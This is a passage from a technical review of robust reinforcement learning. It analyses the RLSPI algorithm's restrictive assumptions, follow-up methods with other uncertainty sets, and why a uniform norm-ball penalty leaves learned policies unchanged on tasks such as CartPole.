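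The second restriction, on new transitions, matters more for robotics. Many simulators are deterministic, meaning that each state and action lead to exactly one next state. Every other next state has probability zero, so only the simulator itself meets the condition. If a real robot arm had slightly more friction than the simulated one, it would move to a slightly different position, which has probability zero in the simulator. The theorems therefore don't cover this kind of error, which RLSPI is meant to guard against.

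Randomness in the simulator does not help much if the uncertainty set is a ball. At $\alpha=0.3$, a ball of radius 0.1 can add almost 0.1 to the probability of any one next state. To keep $\beta$ below 1/2, that state must already have a probability of about 0.14 or more in the simulator. This applies to every state, so the problem can have at most seven states. With a million states, the radius would have to be smaller than one millionth.

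Badrinath and Kalathil acknowledge that Assumption 2 "appears restrictive" and defend it in two ways. First, Bertsekas and Yu used a similar condition in 2009 for off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. A robust learner is in a comparable position, since its data come from a different model than the worst case. This makes it natural to need some condition, but gives a user no reason to expect the condition to hold. Second, RLSPI learned robust policies in their tests even though the tests violated the condition on the discount factor, which is evidence that the algorithm can work without the guarantee.

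Panaganti and Kalathil also describe Assumption 3 as standard for ordinary policy iteration and write that they add nothing to it. But the same requirement becomes severe once there is an uncertainty set. In an ordinary MDP, the simulator is the only model, so Assumption 2 holds with $\beta=\alpha$ when each policy explores for itself.

### How later work changed the conditions

Wang and Zou published the first response, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, in the same year. They criticise both RLSPI and the method of Roy and colleagues for enlarging the uncertainty set to avoid needing the simulator's probabilities. They argue that this makes the set too pessimistic and leads to a "stringent condition" that rules out discount factors close to 1. This is only partly right for RLSPI, because the enlarged set adds the term $\rho\alpha$ to the condition, but the condition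 still requires $2\beta<1$ when the set is exact.

Wang and Zou avoid the problem by choosing a different set. In their model, called R-contamination, the next state follows the simulator with probability $1-R$, and with probability $R$ nature sends the system anywhere it likes. Written for rewards, the worst expected next value is

$$(1-R)\sum_{s'}P^\circ_{s,a}(s')V(s')+R\min_{s'}V(s').$$

One sampled next state is enough to estimate this without bias. The set contains no impossible models, and it allows transitions that the simulator rules out. For a table of values, their robust version of Q-learning finds the optimal robust values at any discount factor, about as fast as the ordinary version. With linear features, the algorithm only evaluates a fixed policy and does not improve it. It converges to a stationary point of an error measure that may have several such points, so the estimate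 it finds need not be the best one.

The set also has a drawback. The minimum over all states in the formula is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is best in a task without an end. The robust policy is therefore the one an ordinary learner would find in an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\alpha(1-R)$, which gives somewhat less weight to future rewards.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), Kalathil among them, come closer to replacing RLSPI's guarantee in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They object that earlier robust methods with function approximation, including RLSPI, explicitly or implicitly assume an oracle that supplies the robust update, however hard it is to compute. For example, RLSPI's closed formula for a ball needs a small matrix of feature products, and computing that matrix requires a sum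 over the whole state space.

They also prove that shrinking an uncertainty set based on an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not guarantee Assumption 2. For every radius, some well-behaved simulator violates it. They show that the projected robust update can be a contraction without the assumption, which corrects Badrinath and Kalathil's claim that the assumption is necessary to prove contraction.

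Their two new uncertainty sets make the robust update easy to estimate. The first, "double sampling", draws several next states from the simulator for the same state and action and lets nature change their weights. With two draws, the worst-case value is

$$\tfrac12\big(V(s'_1)+V(s'_2)\big)-\eta\,|V(s'_1)-V(s'_2)|,$$

where $\eta$ is the radius. The penalty is large where the outcome matters, which RLSPI's uniform ball does not achieve. Assumption 2 holds if $\eta<(1-\alpha)/(2\alpha)$, so any discount factor is possible with a small enough radius. At $\alpha=0.99$ the limit is about 0.005. In their own experiments at that discount factor, Zhou and colleagues used $\eta=1/6$, some 33 times the limit. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state, and it offers no protection if the simulator is deterministic, since both draws are then identical. They added noise to their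 simulated robots for this reason.

The second set compares probability distributions by the expected values of the features. Its worst-case penalty is the radius times the length of the weight vector, excluding the constant feature's weight. This set works for deterministic simulators, and the contraction requires only a small radius, not Assumption 2. But the penalty is again the same in every state, so with linear features and a task that never ends, it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, as a uniform ball does in RLSPI. Like RLSPI's, the derivation also permits negative probabilities, but this causes no error if the radius is small and the simulator gives every next state a positive probability.

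For both sets, Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the optimal robust policy up to an approximation error. Unlike Theorem 3, their result includes a rate. Apart from the approximation error, the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. These bounds are for linear features, so they do not cover the neural-network versions they tested. In a navigation task with one-sided steering noise that was absent in training, both robust versions reached the target every time, while the ordinary algorithm never did.

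Mandal, Srikant and Murthy (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Distributionally Robust TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, remove the limit on the discount factor. They name RLSPI among the methods that rely on "extremely small discount factors". Their method does not require the projected update to be a contraction. In each round, the algorithm freezes its current value estimate, clips it to the range of possible values, and learns the worst-case term for it. It then fits the weights to the resulting robust update by ordinary regression and replaces the frozen estimate with the new one. The regression target stays fixed within a round, so it does not depend on the weights being fitted. From one round to the next, the exact robust Bellman operator shrinks the old error by the factor $\alpha$ in the maximum norm. The errors from individual rounds therefore add up to at most $1/(1-\alpha)$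 times the largest of them, for every $\alpha$ below 1.

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, evaluates fixed policies for uncertainty sets based on the total variation and Wasserstein distances, using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. A later revision learns the optimal robust Q-values directly, for sets based on the chi-square divergence. This method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. The greedy policy's robust value is within $2/(1-\alpha)$ times the largest Q-value error of the optimum. The data are collected by a separate policy that tries every action in every state, so the method also avoids RLSPI's coverage problem with Q-values.

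In exchange, Mandal and colleagues' bound depends on a stricter measure of how well the features fit. In Theorem 3, $\delta$ measures the error in fitting the value functions of the policies that occur, averaged over states. The new bound uses the worst-state error in fitting the robust update of *any* estimate the algorithm could form. This error can be large even if the features represent the optimal values perfectly, and at $\alpha=0.9$ the bound on the policy's loss multiplies the error by up to 200. The chi-square version also keeps one of the old limits on mismatch. The chi-square divergence is infinite for any model that adds a transition that is impossible in the simulator, so with a deterministic simulator the uncertainty set again contains only the simulator.

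## The experiments and what they show

Badrinath and Kalathil trained policies on simulators with default settings, then changed the settings and tested the policies again. They used a chain of ten states to check convergence. The other four tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems. In CartPole, the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, a weak car must climb out of a valley to a flag on the hill. In Acrobot, a pair of linked rods must swing its free end up to a given height. In FrozenLake8x8, the learner walks on a grid of 64 tiles, some of which drop it into water.

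| Task | Reward | What changed in the tests | α for RLSPI and LSPI | α for the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 per step | Random actions; force (default 10), gravity (9.8), pole length (0.5) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| MountainCar | −1 per step, 0 on reaching the flag | Random actions; maximum speed (0.07), engine power (0.0015) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Acrobot | −1 per step, 0 on reaching the height | Random actions | 0.98 | 0.995 |
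| FrozenLake8x8 | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | Random actions | 0.99 | 0.95 |

"Random actions" means that, with some probability, a random action replaces the one the policy chose. On the chain, the discount factor α was 0.9. All these discount factors are far above the theorems' limit of 1/2, so the experiments test the algorithm outside the range the theorems cover.

The features for CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot were Gaussian functions, $\exp(-\|x-\mu\|^2/\sigma)$, typically with three or four evenly spaced centres $\mu$ in each dimension. When a task had only a few actions, each action had its own copy of these functions. FrozenLake used a table. λ was 0 throughout. In each round, the current policy generated between 100 and 3,000 trajectories, depending on the task, each 20 or 200 steps long. Training generally stopped after 10 to 20 rounds.

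LSPI was the main non-robust baseline. The others were Q-learning on CartPole and FrozenLake, DQN on Acrobot, and DDPG on MountainCar. DQN and DDPG both use neural networks; DQN learns Q-values, and DDPG handles continuous actions. The robust baselines were the table-based robust Q-learning of Roy and colleagues, on FrozenLake, and a set of "soft-robust" methods based on *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2018). A soft-robust learner maximises its average return over a distribution of models, because planning for the worst model can make a policy too cautious. It therefore has to train on several models or on their average, while RLSPI trains only on the default one.

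### The reported results

On the chain, both end states give a reward of 1, and every action goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. The best policy moves towards the nearer end. RLSPI found this policy within a few rounds.

The paper plots the Gym results as averages over 100 runs, with a band of half a standard deviation on either side. Badrinath and Kalathil describe RLSPI as "consistently superior" to the non-robust algorithms and comparable with the soft-robust ones, although it uses only linear features. When they changed MountainCar's maximum speed, LSPI's performance fell quickly, while RLSPI's was "fairly robust". On FrozenLake, frequent random actions made every method slower or more likely to end in the water.

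The Q-learning and neural-network baselines used different discount factors from RLSPI, so they optimised different objectives. On CartPole, a reward 20 steps away counted for 36% of an immediate one for RLSPI but only 12% for Q-learning. The comparison with LSPI is better controlled, since both methods used the same discount factors and the same number of trajectories. However, the paper doesn't specify whether a "run" is a new training run or another test of the same policy. If it is another test, the averages are weak evidence of whether retraining would give the same ranking. The paper also omits the step sizes and, for the Gym tasks, the radius of the uncertainty set.

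### A penalty that is the same everywhere

All the experiments use a ball, $\{x:\|x\|_2\le R\}$, as the uncertainty set. The appendix leaves out even the condition that deviations sum to zero, which the main text includes. The lowest value of $x^\top\Phi w$ over this ball is

$$\sigma=-R\,\|\Phi w\|_2=-R\sqrt{w^\top\Phi^\top\Phi w},$$

reached when $x$ points exactly away from the vector of values. Each robust update therefore subtracts the same amount, $\kappa=\alpha R\|\Phi w\|_2$, from the reward in every state.

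The appendix instead prints the term as $+\sqrt{R\,w^\top\Phi^\top\Phi w}$ and cites Roy and colleagues, whose conventions would explain both the plus sign and the square root of $R$. They minimise costs, so their worst case is a maximum and the term is added. They also define a ball by $x^\top Ax\le1$ with $A=R^{-1}I$, which means $\|x\|_2^2\le R$, so its radius is $\sqrt R$, although they call it $R$. For a learner that maximises reward over the ball stated in the RLSPI paper, the term should be $-R\|\Phi w\|_2$. If the code used the printed formula unchanged, it added a bonus instead of subtracting a penalty.

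The evaluation equation shows why such a penalty leaves the policy unchanged in a task without an end, provided the features can represent a constant. Let $\Phi w^\circ$ be the values that ordinary evaluation finds for some policy, so that $\Phi w^\circ=\Pi(r+\alpha P^\circ_\pi\Phi w^\circ)$. The robust version has to satisfy

$$\Phi w=\Pi\big(r-\kappa\mathbf 1+\alpha P^\circ_\pi\Phi w\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Subtracting a constant from all next-state values lowers their expectation by that constant, and the projection leaves constants alone. The solution is therefore

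$$\Phi w=\Phi w^\circ-\frac{\kappa}{1-\alpha}\mathbf 1.$$

If RLSPI starts from the same policy with and without the ball, and each evaluation converges, both runs will produce the same policy in each round.

The ten-state chain is such a task. It never terminates, and its features are polynomials up to degree 2, which include a constant. Under the best policy, the exact ordinary values run from 9.02 at the ends to 5.47 in the middle. A ball of radius 0.01 lowers all ten by 1.61, and moving towards the nearer end is still best. The ball in the experiment was probably much smaller, because the paper sets the radius to 0.01 divided by the Frobenius norm of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the polynomials use the state numbers 0 to 9 without rescaling, the radius is about 0.0000005, and the values change by roughly 0.0001. With the printed formula, they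 would change by 0.1 to 0.2. In either case, the experiment shows that the algorithm can converge to a good policy, but not that the policy is more robust than LSPI's.

Leaving out the sum-to-zero condition also makes the penalty depend on the general level of the values as well as on their differences, so lowering the values changes the penalty, which changes the values again. With $n$ states, the equation for this uniform cut is certain to have exactly one solution only if $R$ is below $(1-\alpha)/(\alpha\sqrt n)$. At $\alpha=0.95$ and a million states, that is about 0.00005. Above this limit there may be two solutions or none. With the condition, the penalty depends only on differences between values, so this problem does not arise.

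### Tasks that end

The Gym tasks do end, and their Gaussian features do not include an exact constant, so the argument for the chain does not carry over directly. A different argument covers CartPole. At λ = 0, RLSPE(λ) converges to weights that satisfy $Aw+b+C(w)=0$, where $A$, $b$ and $C$ are the long-run averages of the quantities it tracks. Every step in CartPole earns a reward of 1, so $b$ is simply the average feature vector. The penalty is also the same at every step, so $C(w)=-\kappa b$. This gives

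$$Aw=-(1-\kappa)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=(1-\kappa)\,w^\circ,$$

and substituting this into the definition of $\kappa$ gives

$$1-\kappa=\frac{1}{1+\alpha R\|\Phi w^\circ\|_2}.$$

This factor is always positive, so the penalty shrinks all Q-values by the same proportion and does not change which action is best in any state. This holds for any features and any radius.

In MountainCar and Acrobot, every step except the last gives a reward of −1. If the values are exact, the penalty changes each ordinary Q-value $Q^\circ$ into $(1+\alpha\kappa)Q^\circ-\kappa$, which again preserves the ranking. The same is true of fitted values if the features can represent a constant. Gaussian bumps cannot represent one exactly, so the penalty could change the policy here. Any change would come from errors in fitting the constant, though, and there is no particular reason for it to make the policy more robust.

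FrozenLake is the only task where the penalty can change the policy even with exact values, because the penalty favours short episodes, including those that end in the water. At $\alpha=0.99$, ending an episode early can avoid up to $100\kappa$ in later deductions. With the printed plus sign, each extra step would add a bonus, which would discourage falling into the water but also weaken the incentive to reach the goal quickly.

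The derivation for CartPole is hard to reconcile with the reported results. Four of the nine sets of test curves are for CartPole, and Badrinath and Kalathil attribute RLSPI's good performance to the uncertainty set, which they say captures changes in the parameters. But according to their formulas, RLSPI and LSPI should learn the same CartPole policy if they train on the same data and the evaluation converges, so the reported advantage must have another cause. RLSPI updates its weights gradually and stops at a tolerance, so its weights may differ from those LSPI solves for directly. The training samples may have differed by chance, or the code may not follow the formulas exactly. Running RLSPI with a radius of zero would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not include such a test.

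### What others have found about norm balls

Roy and colleagues came close to this observation in 2017. They wrote that, when the uncertainty set is a ball, the robust step "simply corresponds to adding fixed noise during every update", but they did not say what this implies for the policy.

The consequence follows in one line from a formula published later. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derived the robust update for balls in any $L_p$ norm. For the Euclidean norm and known rewards, it is

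$$\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\alpha\sum_{s'}P^\circ_{s,a}(s')V(s')-\alpha R_{s,a}\,\|V-\bar v\mathbf 1\|_2\Big],$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of $V$ over all states. If the radius $R_{s,a}$ is the same for every state and action, the last term lowers all values equally in a task without an end, so it does not affect which action is best. Their formula contains the spread of the values, not their full length, because they require deviations to sum to zero. They call an earlier paper's setting "unrealistic" for omitting this condition, a criticism that also applies to the ball in the RLSPI appendix.

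*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), helps to explain why every action incurs the penalty. It shows that the worst transition model is a "rank-one perturbation" of the simulator. The next-state probabilities change in the same direction for every state and action, and only the size of the change can vary. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this direction as away from high-value states and towards low-value ones. With a uniform ball, the size is also the same everywhere, so the penalty is the same whatever the learner does.

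A robust policy can differ greatly from the ordinary one. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) constructs a problem with three states and two actions in which the policy that is best in the simulator does worse, under the worst model, than choosing actions at random. In a task without an end, apart from errors in fitting a constant, a ball can make the two policies differ only if its shape or size varies between states or actions.

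The simplest way to do this is to use larger radii where the simulator is less reliable, but the designer then needs to know where that is. Another option, also considered in the paper on s-rectangular sets, is to forbid transitions that are impossible in the simulator. Nature can then only move probability between the states an action can reach in the simulator. The penalty depends on how much the values of those states differ, so a robust learner again prefers actions whose outcomes have similar values. But if the simulator is deterministic, each action reaches only one state and the penalty is zero.

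A third option is an s-rectangular set, which limits the total deviation across all actions in a state. Kumar and colleagues show that the penalty is then multiplied by a norm of the policy's action probabilities. In the Euclidean case, this norm is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt2$ for one that chooses evenly between two. Randomising therefore reduces the penalty, and the best policy may mix several actions, taking each with a probability proportional to its advantage. RLSPI could not learn such a policy because its policies are deterministic.

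A uniform penalty lowers all values by the same amount, so it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It can still matter if a policy has to meet a fixed standard, because it can push the policy below that standard. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this kind of problem in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, where a policy must keep its worst-case return on each safety constraint above a given threshold.

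### The radius and the features

Badrinath and Kalathil mention two weaknesses of their experiments, the first being that they did not tune the radius. They believe tuning it would make RLSPI's policies more robust, but their formulas imply that the radius makes no difference on CartPole. Roy and colleagues tuned the size of their sets by cross-validation on tasks that included FrozenLake and Acrobot. They found that the average score was "somewhat erratic" as a function of size and blamed the small number of samples. The results would look similar if the ball had only a weak effect on the policy.

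The second weakness is that linear features may not scale to tasks with many dimensions. With three bumps per dimension on a full grid, CartPole's four state variables need 81 features for each action. The seven-joint robot arm, with 14 state variables, would need about 4.8 million. RLSPE(λ) also has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per feature.

Panaganti and Kalathil addressed this problem with two co-authors in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration, replaces the linear features with any class of functions, such as neural networks. It learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without needing to run the policy it is evaluating. It also replaces the ball with a set based on total variation distance, which contains the distributions obtained by moving up to a share $\tau$ of the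 probability from some next states to others.

The algorithm assumes that there is a "fail state" that earns nothing and cannot be left, such as a robot lying on the ground. If rewards are never negative, this state has the lowest possible value, zero. The worst expected next value is then

$$\max_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s'\sim P^\circ_{s,a}}\big[\min(V(s'),\eta)\big]-\tau\eta\Big\}.$$

The worst-case model moves probability from the states with the highest values to the fail state, and $\eta$ is the lowest value among the states that lose probability. If an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the expected value of the next state is 7 in the worst case, compared with 8 in the simulator.

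The best $\eta$ depends on the state and action, and finding it separately for each pair would be impossible in a large problem. The algorithm therefore trains a function $g(s,a)$ to predict it by minimising an average loss over the data. It then fits the Q-function to the resulting robust targets by regression, and repeats both steps. A single recorded next state is enough to estimate the expectation without bias, so the algorithm does not need to know $P^\circ$.

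The main theorem covers every discount factor below 1. The gap between the learned policy and the best robust one shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, apart from errors due to the choice of function class and a term that vanishes with more rounds. The theorem assumes that the data cover the relevant states and actions well and that the functions can closely fit the result of each robust update. In the experiments, which include CartPole and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned policies lost less performance than non-robust ones as the dynamics changed.

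Unlike RLSPI's ball, this set can change the policy in a task that never ends, because the penalty depends on where each action leads. If the simulator is deterministic, each action leads to a single next state $s'$ and has a worst-case next value of $(1-\tau)V(s')$, so the robust policy is the ordinary policy for a discount factor of $\alpha(1-\tau)$.
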